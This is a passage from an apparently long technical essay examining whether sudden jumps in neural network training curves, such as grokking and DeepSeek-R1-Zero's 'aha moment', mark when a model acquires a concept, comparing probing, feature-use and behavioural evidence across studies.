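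The conditions for such a drop exist in language models. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, trained models with up to 787 million weights and found that they usually operate close to the limit beyond which overshooting makes training unstable. In one test, a simplified model of the loss stayed stable at the learning rate in use but diverged at a rate 20% higher. Training was no longer near this limit once the learning rate had become small enough. The experiments didn't measure how much of a typical drop in loss comes from settling.

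A change in the training data can have a much larger effect. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) used the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems to test copies of the open language model OLMo-3 from successive stages of its training. The model scored 0.1% after the first stage and 35.7% after the second, called mid-training, for which its developers had added examples of written-out reasoning. The model may well have learned mathematical concepts from those examples. But the rise began only after the developers changed the data, and such a change can teach many things at once.

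A less obvious cause is rounding error in softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the right answer leads all the others combined by a margin m, the total is proportional to 1 + e^(−m). In the standard 32-bit number format, this rounds to 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The computer then gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly zero, so training stops raising its score but keeps lowering the scores of the wrong answers. This imbalance distorts the training.

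This error can delay a jump or prevent it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that networks generalised on the usual grokking tasks without weight decay when they used more precise numbers or a replacement for softmax. Arithmetic errors therefore caused part of what looked like slow learning.

The same fault can make the loss rise suddenly. Adam, a common training method, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. While the gradients are almost zero, the divisor shrinks. If the margin on a few examples then falls back below 16.6, their gradients return to full size and Adam divides them by a tiny number. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that the resulting step is typically about 50 times larger than the one before and returns the loss to the level of random guessing. The spikes disappeared when they used 64-bit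 numbers for the loss calculation alone. On modular division, test accuracy jumped with each spike, so here sudden gains on a mathematical task coincided with a rounding error.

The spikes do not always help. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrites the formula to prevent the rounding error and compares it with the ordinary one. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the networks with the corrected formula generalised sooner for all five seeds and reached 100% accuracy on average, against 94% with the ordinary formula. On the task a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% with the ordinary formula. With the corrected formula, accuracy kept rising to 85%. Spikes can seem useful in networks that rescale their activations before the last layer and have no weight decay, because each spike leaves the weights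 larger. Later steps then change the weights by a smaller proportion, which has the same effect as an unplanned cut in the learning rate.

Even a minor setting can determine whether the spikes occur. Adam uses a tiny number ε to prevent division by zero, and with weight decay the margin settles near ln(1/ε). At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, this value is 18.4, above the limit of 16.6, and the ordinary formula produces spikes. At 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, just below the limit, and the spikes do not appear.

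This evidence supports limited scepticism. Rounding affects when a network generalises and how abruptly, but it can't produce correct answers to sums the network has never seen. The corrected networks also learned modular addition, and they learned it sooner. Barron and colleagues also note that margins this large are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

### Grokking without a clear concept

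The sceptics' strongest example is a network that groks a task with no concept in it, or at least none that the network learns at the jump. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) found grokking in linear networks trained to imitate a fixed linear rule on random numerical inputs. They solved the equations for the whole course of training and concluded that the sharp rise in test accuracy can be an artefact of how one measures accuracy.

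An invented example shows how accuracy can jump suddenly without the network learning a concept. Suppose an output counts as right if it is within a certain tolerance of the true value. The network fits its training data quickly, but its starting weights leave random errors on new inputs. Weight decay halves the size of these errors every 1,000 steps.

| Step | Typical error on new inputs, in multiples of the tolerance | Test accuracy |
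|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 31 | 3% |
| 8,000 | 3.9 | 20% |
| 9,000 | 2.0 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 11,000 | 0.5 | 96% |

Accuracy hardly moves for 5,000 steps and then climbs from 20% to 96% within 3,000, while the error shrinks at the same rate throughout. Accuracy jumps when the typical error falls below the tolerance. The linear rule could be called a concept, since it applies to unseen cases, but the network doesn't start learning anything new at step 9,000 or 10,000.

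The timing of the jump in this example also depends on the size of the starting weights. If they were 32 times smaller, the errors would start at the values the table gives for step 5,000, and the jump would come 5,000 steps earlier. Larger starting weights would delay the jump. Researchers have produced grokking on ordinary data such as images, where it does not normally occur, by making the starting weights much larger. This fits Kumar and colleagues' account, in which large starting weights make training lazier.

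Grokking does not require a neural network. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) demonstrates it in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. The gap between training and test accuracy grew when the researchers added irrelevant numbers to each input, which made the rule to be learned harder to find without changing it.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that there is little value in explaining grokking for its own sake. Grokking appears mostly on small artificial datasets and often looks striking only because of the chosen score, and attempts to find it in realistic training had failed. They illustrate the danger with a parody theory that fits the data but is useless for anything else. They rounded a network's weights, counted how many were prime numbers, and showed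 that this count closely follows test performance during grokking.

However, they don't recommend ignoring grokking. They think it is useful for testing general theories of how networks learn, and say it has led, for example, to the search for better progress measures and the discovery of the softmax problem.

One contrived counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every jump marks a concept, and the linear networks provide it. But they rely on inflated weights and irrelevant inputs, so they are weak evidence of how often such jumps occur in ordinary training. Most of the clean examples of jumps that do involve a concept, including modular addition, are also small artificial tasks.

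A sudden change inside a network is not necessarily an improvement either. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, counted abrupt changes in how well image networks' activations separated the classes of images. On one standard dataset, 18-layer networks averaged 0.7 such changes per run and reached 85.5% accuracy, while 101-layer networks averaged 8.7 and reached 74.0%. The difference seems to be due to depth, because the count did not predict accuracy among networks of the same depth.

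### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known recent claim about a sudden change of this kind comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concerns a model's ability to notice and correct its own mistakes. DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model wrote out solutions, a program checked the final answers, and training made successful solutions more likely. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning at this stage. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

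DeepSeek used the term "aha moment" for a sudden increase in its model's use of the word "wait", and interpreted the increase as a distinct change in how the model reasons. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation.

The most visible jump in the curves, in both accuracy and response length, came at step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek attributes the jump to that change, which is a simpler explanation than a new concept. Reflective words as a group gradually became five to seven times more frequent, but "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The spike came close to the change in the limit, and a model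 may simply write "wait" more often when its responses can be longer. A second run with the old limit would be needed to tell whether the change caused the spike.

Other groups soon looked for the same effect. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open project with a similar training method, reports a "step moment" near step 680, when the reward, the length of responses and the length of correct responses with reflective words all started to grow faster. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), nine of ten models wrote longer responses after training, but most of the Qwen2.5 models showed no increase in reflective behavior.

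Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. It already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work, so this behaviour existed before the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. R1-Zero did so more often, but its self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

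They also found two ways in which the curves can mislead. The first is that responses grow longer partly as a side effect of the training formula. DeepSeek's training method divides the penalty for a wrong response by the number of tokens in it, so each token in a wrong 4,000-token response receives a quarter of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token one. This favours long wrong responses. When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division, wrong responses became much shorter and the model reasoned just as well.

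A small Qwen model averaged 33.1% accuracy on five mathematics tests when given only the questions, but 7.9% when the researchers put the questions into DeepSeek's prompt format. Reinforcement learning could raise the lower score to about 40%. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve would credit training with a gain of 32 points, although 25 of them restored what the model could already do without the format.

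Kou and colleagues then traced where the word "wait" comes from. They examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly used it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 models the word stayed rarer than one in 20,000 tokens. The 32-billion-weight model from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, partly because its base model did badly with the prompt format, and it wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. In OLMo-3, the word became a hundred times more frequent during mid-training, when the mathematics score also rose to 35.7%. Models usually pick up the word from their training data, and they can improve a great deal without it.

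Reinforcement learning can still change how a model uses "wait" after the model has learned to use it. In OLMo-3, it raised the word's frequency from about 5 to about 13 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues took partial solutions, inserted an arithmetic error into one copy of each, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar expression within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, these expressions distinguished errors from correct steps better, but the model also used them more readily in general. The increase therefore reflects both some improvement in spotting mistakes and a greater overall tendency to write the word.

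## Whether a concept counts as acquired when it is represented, used or shown

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model already checked its work before reinforcement learning, so whether the model acquired self-correction during that training depends on what counts as having it. Part of the dispute about jumps in loss and accuracy curves also depends on what counts as having a concept. People who think the jump marks when a network acquires a concept usually date acquisition by correct answers on new cases, while people who think the jump comes late date it by something inside the network. Both can be right about the same training run. Researchers have dated when networks represent, use and show a concept, but rarely in the same network.

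### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) dated many concepts by when a probe could read them in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and training pushes the network towards the moves the search favoured.

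In this study, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while a more complex one scores how freely the pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten evaluation rules, and wrote 116 of their own. Under this definition, a concept need not be useful for anything. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) later used a narrower definition, in which a concept is a unit of knowledge that one can pass on to another player or program to help it solve a task.

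For every concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of the network's 20 layers at each checkpoint they examined. A linear probe multiplies every activation in the layer by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the 16,384 activations. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions in human games, and the researchers tested them on other positions. AlphaZero's own weights stayed fixed. The score for a numerical concept is

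r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average).

If guessing the average is typically off by 2 pawns and the probe by 1, the score is 1 − 1²/2² = 0.75.

The study compares these scores with three controls:

- **Raw input.** A probe can count the pieces directly from the board, so a high score for the number of pieces says nothing about training.
- **An untrained network.** Even random weights turn the input into thousands of new quantities, and some of these may happen to help a probe.
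- **Random labels.** If a probe could predict random numbers from the activations, it would be fitting noise.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, that the random-label score was zero everywhere.

Another kind of control keeps the information in the input but destroys its meaning. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Following a procedure by Hewitt and Liang, they moved each cell to a random new place, the same on every board. They trained a second probe on these scrambled boards and subtracted its accuracy from that of the probe trained on normal boards. The difference was small for two patterns, called ladder escapes and bottlenecks, because probes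 could recognise them even on scrambled boards. These patterns may have been easy to recognise because they lie along the edge and can take few forms.

In chess, probes predicted many concepts poorly until about training step 32,000 of 1,000,000, and then their results improved quickly. One of the most complex concepts was Stockfish's overall score for a position. The probes' r² for it began to rise substantially after step 16,000, passed 0.75 in the middle layers by step 64,000, and levelled off by step 128,000. A second training run gave similar results.

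### How much the chess dates can support

The last of these dates is harder to interpret because the learning rate fell from 0.2 to 0.02 after 100,000 steps. The rise near step 32,000 came long before this cut, so the cut cannot have caused it. But each step after the cut changed the weights much less, so the scores may have levelled off because the network was changing more slowly, and not because it had finished learning. The score for material, Stockfish's estimate of what the pieces are worth, also fell in the later layers after about 100,000 steps. Repeating the run with the cut at a different step would show whether the timing of these changes depends on it.

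McGrath and colleagues saved the network every 1,000 steps, but the steps they report for the probes (16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000) double each time. If their curves have no points in between, the score could have levelled off anywhere between 64,000 and 128,000, before or after the cut. A rise "around 32,000" could likewise be a jump within 1,000 steps or a steady climb over more than 16,000. Probe results spaced this far apart can show that a concept became readable early in training, but not that it did so abruptly.

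McGrath and colleagues also concede that no score between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a concept is present. The network counts as representing Stockfish's score soon after step 16,000 if the threshold is just above zero, and by step 64,000 if it is 0.75. They find a sharp jump to a high score more convincing than a slow rise, but present this as an intuition.

A probe can also score low when the network does represent the concept. For example, the network might encode a threat to the queen in the activations for whichever square the queen occupies. A probe limited to a few activations would then cover only the squares where queens are most often threatened. For some concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, the score peaked in an early layer and dropped in later ones. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe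 can't read.

A network may represent a concept differently from the definition used to test for it. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's prediction of Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations was furthest off. In 12 of them, the predicted score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to predict the rest. The probe could have reached a perfect r² only if the network's activations had reproduced the formula's omission.

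### Why a readable concept may do nothing

Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". One of its activations, n, is +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. Another, m, does the same for the most recent noun. The model writes "are" if

w₁·n + w₂·m

is positive. Here n = +1 and m = −1. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 the total is −1, so the model writes "is", although a probe could read the number of the subject from n without a single error. Setting n to zero would change none of the model's answers. If training then raises w₁ to 2, the total becomes +1 and the model writes "are". It has started to use the concept without any change in how it represents it.

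McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from a few Stockfish concepts. Material had a measurable weight in the prediction by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility had one only after step 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from step 32,000. These weights come closer than a probe to showing that the network uses a concept, but they are still correlations. A network that relied on something that usually accompanies king safety would give the same result.

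An intervention would be a better test of whether a chess network uses a concept, but it is difficult to change a position so that only one concept changes. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations avoids this problem but can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, and its output may then be meaningless.

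Comparing checkpoints adds another difficulty, because the activations that carry a concept at one checkpoint may not carry it at the next. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, dealt with this by training a crosscoder, a small network that rewrites the activations of several checkpoints as sums of shared features:

activations at checkpoint c ≈ Σ fᵢ · dᵢ(c) + a constant

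A feature's strength fᵢ on a given piece of text is the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own direction dᵢ(c) for the feature. If a checkpoint lacks the feature, that direction has almost zero length. A penalty keeps most strengths at zero, so each feature responds to few tokens. The researchers named features by reading the passages that activated them most.

They then estimated how much each feature contributed to subject–verb agreement. A feature's effect is the change in ln p(wrong verb) − ln p(right verb) when they set its strength to zero. For example, if removing a feature lowers the probability of the right verb from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises that of the wrong verb from 0.2 to 0.3, the difference rises from −1.10 to −0.29, so the effect is 0.81. To compare checkpoints, they divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effect sizes across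 all checkpoints. The table gives these shares for four features of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, after different amounts of training.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
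| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied more on features for particular strings of letters early in training, and more on features for grammatical classes later. Its accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about the same. Most of the features that mattered most at 4 billion tokens still mattered at the end, but others became important only after accuracy had levelled off. When the model began to "use the concept" therefore depends on whether recognising "-ans" as a plural ending counts as using it.

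BLOOM, a multilingual model, was about as accurate on grammatical agreement after training on 55 billion tokens as after 341 billion. But at the later checkpoint, different languages shared more of their ten most important features, especially languages in the Latin script. If the concept is grammatical number across languages, rather than in English or French alone, the accuracy curve places its acquisition too early.

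Bayazit and colleagues used a gradient calculation to approximate the effect of removing features, which they acknowledge does not guarantee a causal effect. The shares also count a feature the same whether it pushes the model towards the right verb or the wrong one. Because they compared only three checkpoints, a feature that matters at 286 billion tokens but not at 4 billion could have formed at any time in between.

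### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

In AlphaZero, play changed at about the same time as the probes' scores. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the probability the network gave to four standard replies to the opening move 1. e4 rose from about 20% to 80%. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games played between checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He judged that the network understood the value of pieces only crudely at step 16,000 but well at step 32,000, when it won all 100 games against the earlier version. He saw a better grasp of king safety at step 64,000.

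Play is a natural test for a chess program, but the results of other tests can depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and mark the answers, as with the Collatz answers that were wrong only by a power of two. Park and colleagues' image generators had an ability that ordinary prompts could not yet bring out. The researchers trained them on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, using numbers to specify size and colour. At first, a generator given this new combination drew something close to one it had seen.

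Across five runs with different seeds, ordinary prompts produced small blue circles almost every time from about step 8,000 in some runs, but never did so reliably in the others. Two other methods produced the circles reliably in all five runs from about step 6,000. One added or subtracted the component for a property, such as blue, in the model's internal activations. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

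The timing suggests that the interventions revealed an ability instead of creating one, as a strong enough intervention might. Neither method worked much before step 6,000, and both began to work at about the same step whatever the seed. Park and colleagues also took the part of a successful model that processes prompts and transplanted it into earlier checkpoints of the same run. With this part, checkpoints from about when the other methods began to work could draw small blue circles. The model could evidently already combine size and colour, but it still had to learn to connect the prompt to that ability.

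Neither the loss nor the accuracy curve showed when the ability appeared. This supports the view that the curves show a concept only after the network has learned it. But Park and colleagues describe the hidden ability as also emerging suddenly, and they contrast this with the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues measured during grokking.

The gap was wider with photographs of celebrities. Park and colleagues withheld pictures of women with hats and trained a generator for 2 million steps. Interventions began to produce the missing combination at around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts never did so reliably, so by the standard of ordinary prompts the model never acquired the concept.

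He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, looked for a similar gap in language models and traced one cause to the readout. The readout is a model's last matrix, which converts its final activations into a score for each possible token. It corresponds to the weights w₁ and w₂ in the example of the keys. The readout also has to be learned, and early in training it can lag behind the activations.

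In Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of Pythia-1B, a probe could read whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512 of 143,000. At that step, the model itself still chose between singular and plural verb forms at chance. Replacing its readout with one from another intermediate checkpoint did not improve its accuracy. Probes that received only the words of the prompt, or random numbers, stayed near chance, so neither surface clues nor the probe's flexibility explains its high accuracy.

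To test whether the readout affects the timing, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between what a probe could read and what the model's output expressed. The gap closed by step 1,024 at normal speed and at four times that speed, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of normal speed. The final losses differed by at most 0.06, so the readout's learning speed affected when the outputs showed what the model represented but had little effect on the finished model. The evidence is limited to one run per setting, in models with 31 million weights. The probed property was also hardly an abstract concept, since it was how common the next token is.

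### When behaviour comes first

These results suggest that a network represents a concept before showing it, but the Hex study found the reverse. One of its nine concepts is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other and stay connected. For each concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions that the program would win only if it replied correctly. Performance on these tests improved by 5% over its starting level before probe accuracy did.

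The program as a whole shows the concept before its network represents it, which Lovering and colleagues attribute to the search. By trying out moves, the search can find the winning reply even if the network does not recognise the bridge. Training then teaches the network to imitate the search, and the network gradually comes to represent the bridge. The study did not test whether the program plays worse when its network misreads a bridge, so it establishes when the concept is shown and represented, but not when it is used.

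Failing a test does not always mean that a program lacks the concept either. In Hex, a "dead" cell is one that can no longer affect the result, and good players never fill it. At the end of training, the program still wasted moves on such cells in about a quarter of the tests. Probes also detected this concept less well than most others, so the program may have learned it poorly. But a wasted move does not change the result once the game is decided, so training did little to make the program show whatever it had learned.

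### One concept, several dates

We can compare all three criteria for subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models. Each training step used about 2 million tokens, so 1 billion tokens correspond to about step 500 and 4 billion to about step 2,000. These points in training come from two models of different sizes and different test sentences, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What counts as having the concept | Model and source | Date |
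|---|---|---|
| Represented: a probe reads the subject's number almost perfectly | Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues | by step 512 |
| Used: features for word pieces such as "-ans" affect the choice of verb | Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues | by about step 500 |
| Used: a feature for plural nouns for people affects it | Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues | mostly between about steps 500 and 2,000 |
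| Shown: the model prefers the right verb over 90% of the time | Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues | by about step 2,000 |
| Used: a feature for prepositions affects it | Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues | mostly after about step 2,000 |

Reliable answers appeared up to four times as late as a readable representation, after about 3 billion more tokens. But step 512 is only 0.4% of the way through training and step 2,000 is only 1.4%, so on an ordinary graph of all 143,000 steps the two would look like a single event at the left edge.

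He and colleagues also measured Pythia-1B between these dates. At step 1,000 it chose the right verb in 80% of one set of sentences, but it still ranked "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When they applied the finished model's readout to the same activations, "are" ranked higher and accuracy on the set rose to 92.5%. This gain is hard to interpret, because accuracy fell to 56.6% when they first rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

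The gap is widest if we ask when the model began to use the features that carry agreement at the end of training. Many of them already mattered at step 2,000, but the feature for prepositions had almost no effect then. It became important at some point in the remaining 98.6% of training, while accuracy on agreement hardly changed.

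## Whether changes inside the network come before or after the jump

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that a certain internal signal causes and predicts grokking, partly because memorisation also comes before grokking and nobody takes it for the moment when a network learns the rule. In new experiments, all 179 small transformers that grokked had memorised their training data beforehand, and on average memorisation came even earlier than the internal signals. The timing of the main signal was also only weakly related to the timing of grokking (rank correlation 0.18).

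An early change is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning a concept. The evidence is stronger if the change comes later in networks that jump later and does not occur in networks that never jump.

### Concept Energy in language models

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for early changes in two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. Their measure, Concept Energy, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's activations, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each activation. They calculate it separately for each concept, layer and checkpoint:

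1. Train a linear probe to read the concept, and take the k directions among the d activations that the probe relies on.
2. Calculate the gradient g on several thousand tokens, and find the share of it that falls on the concept's directions: share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖², where the columns of U are the k directions.
3. Divide by k/d, the share that k random directions would receive on average, and take the logarithm to base 2.
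4. Do the same for a control probe, which learns labels assigned to words at random, and subtract the result.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations and both probes use 10 directions. Ten random directions would receive 1% of the gradient. If the concept's directions receive 8% and the control's receive 2%, Concept Energy is log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2. This means the loss is more sensitive to the concept's directions than to those a probe would find by memorising words.

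The 12 concepts included parts of speech, types of named entity and simpler properties such as how common a word is. Wang and colleagues compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in decodability, which is the probe's score minus a control probe's score. Over 19 checkpoints, the peak came before the steepest rise for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

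This comparison makes Concept Energy more likely to appear earlier, because it uses the first peak of the Concept Energy curve but the steepest rise of the other curve, which may not be its first. Wang and colleagues chose the first peak because their hypothesis is about the first time the loss becomes sensitive to a concept. They also report results under other definitions. The table gives the number of concepts for which Concept Energy came earlier, at about the same time, or later.

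| Date used for Concept Energy | Smaller model: earlier / same / later | Larger model: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Under the last definition, there is hardly any consistent order. The loss still often becomes sensitive to a concept early, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that most of this sensitivity comes before the probe can read the concept.

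About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. In one layer of the larger model, Concept Energy for word frequency peaked early, fell, then rose again and ended high. Repeated peaks can occur after decodability has levelled off, which makes it hard to identify a single moment when the model learned the concept.

For subject–verb agreement, Wang and colleagues also measured behaviour. In the smaller model, decodability rose fastest around step 297, Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, and agreement accuracy rose fastest around step 1,414. The checkpoints are too far apart to tell which of the first two came first, but both came well before the change in accuracy. Concept Energy was therefore a better early sign than the accuracy curve here, but no better than a probe. Wang and colleagues point out that it also does not show that the model uses the concept.

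### Rank compression during grokking

Grokking allows a stricter test, because the time of the jump can vary widely between seeds. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 transformers on addition modulo 97. The 29 that grokked had all memorised their training data by step 250, but the step at which they reached 95% test accuracy, which Mehendale and Chopra call the onset, ranged from 6,500 to 21,000. A change inside the network due to memorisation should come at about the same step in every run, while a change due to grokking should come later in runs with a later onset.

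They tracked the effective rank of the network's weight tables, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in a table. If the patterns have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, scaled to add up to 1, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 70% of the total strength and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. Earlier researchers had seen the rank fall around the time of grokking and suggested that pressure towards simpler weights causes the jump.

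The rank of the weight matrix that feeds the transformer's hidden units fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset of the jump, whether the onset was early or late. The rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked, but by only 15–23% in seven that memorised without grokking. These figures exclude the first 4,000 steps, when weight decay lowers the rank by shrinking the random starting weights. This early fall in rank precedes every jump, but it also occurs in networks that never jump.

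Timing alone does not show what causes what, so Mehendale and Chopra also forced the rank to be low from the start. They replaced a weight table with the product of two narrower ones, which limits the number of patterns it can hold. Using two tables changes training even when the rank is not limited, so they compared each rank-limited network with a control that also used two tables but did not limit the rank.

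In a simpler network without attention, the original version took about 12,500 steps to grok, the control took 1,700, and a version capped at rank 32 took 4,100. The cap seems to make grokking three times as fast when compared with the original, but the capped version took more than twice as many steps as the control.

In the transformer, caps on the embedding, the table that turns each input number into activations, usually prevented grokking within the training budget.

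| Highest rank allowed in the embedding | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|
| No limit (control) | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 1 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 0 of 5 |

Of the 20 capped runs, 15 failed, even though the finished network needs only about eight directions of the embedding and most of the caps were well above that. The results are noisy, since rank 24 did much better than rank 32, but there is no evidence in them that a low rank helps. Capping the table that feeds the hidden units at rank 32, 24 or 16 did not make the average onset earlier either. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause.

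The caps show that forcing the rank down early does not help. Evidence that a network can grok without compression comes from the simpler network, whose effective rank was still near its maximum when test accuracy reached 100%. The rank began to fall an average of about 6,400 steps after the onset, and compression followed the onset in all 45 runs across three tasks.

Even when a change comes before the jump, researchers can't necessarily use it to make the jump happen sooner. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that on modular arithmetic the loss became much more sharply curved across the path the weights were following, 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalised. Increasing this curvature did not make them generalise sooner. Suppressing movement across the path prevented grokking, so this movement seems necessary.

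### Why the order depends on definitions

In Mehendale and Chopra's results, whether compression starts before or after grokking depends on the accuracy threshold used to define grokking. Rank fell most steeply after the onset, but it began falling about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy already averaged 34% (chance is about 1%). Compression therefore starts before grokking if the threshold is 95%, but after it in 28 of 29 runs if the threshold is 10%.

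The same problem affects restricted loss, which measures performance with only the general method's frequencies, and excluded loss, which measures it without them. In these runs, restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before the onset, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps before. But test accuracy already averaged 16% at 3,000 steps before the onset, so the accuracy curve was rising before either loss reached its halfway point.

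The order can also depend on which point on the accuracy curve counts as the jump. Suppose accuracy follows a symmetrical S-curve and takes 2,000 steps to climb from 10% to 90%. It rises fastest about 1,340 steps before it reaches 95%. An internal change 900 steps after the steepest point comes after the jump if the jump is defined as that point, but about 440 steps before it if the jump is defined as reaching 95%.

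The order can also depend on the time scale. Wang and colleagues looked for the largest rise in decodability per unit of logarithmic time, which treats steps 500 to 1,000 as the same length as steps 5,000 to 10,000. Suppose a probe's score at step t is t/(t + 1,000) of its final value. The score rises fastest at the very start on an ordinary time scale, but at step 1,000 on a logarithmic one. A peak in Concept Energy at step 300 would therefore come after the steepest rise on the ordinary scale and before it on the logarithmic scale.

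The step number also roughly doubled from one checkpoint to the next in that study, so Wang and colleagues treated two events as simultaneous if their step numbers differed by less than a factor of √2 (about 1.41).

They then averaged the dates over layers, which can produce a date when very little happened. In the larger model, decodability of word frequency rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The average falls between these two periods, when at most one of the 14 layers averaged had its fastest rise.

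Even with the same network, measure and threshold, whether the internal change appears before or after the jump can depend on how a researcher lists the possible answers. Sivasankar trained networks to multiply modulo a prime p and averaged each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer. The measure shows how many units follow a wave of the same frequency along the list of answers. Modulo 7, the usual list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. In the list 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, each number is three times the previous one, modulo 7, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding their positions. Waves that fit multiplication look regular in this second list but scrambled in the first.

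The table shows when the measure first reached a fixed threshold, on average over the runs in which it did.

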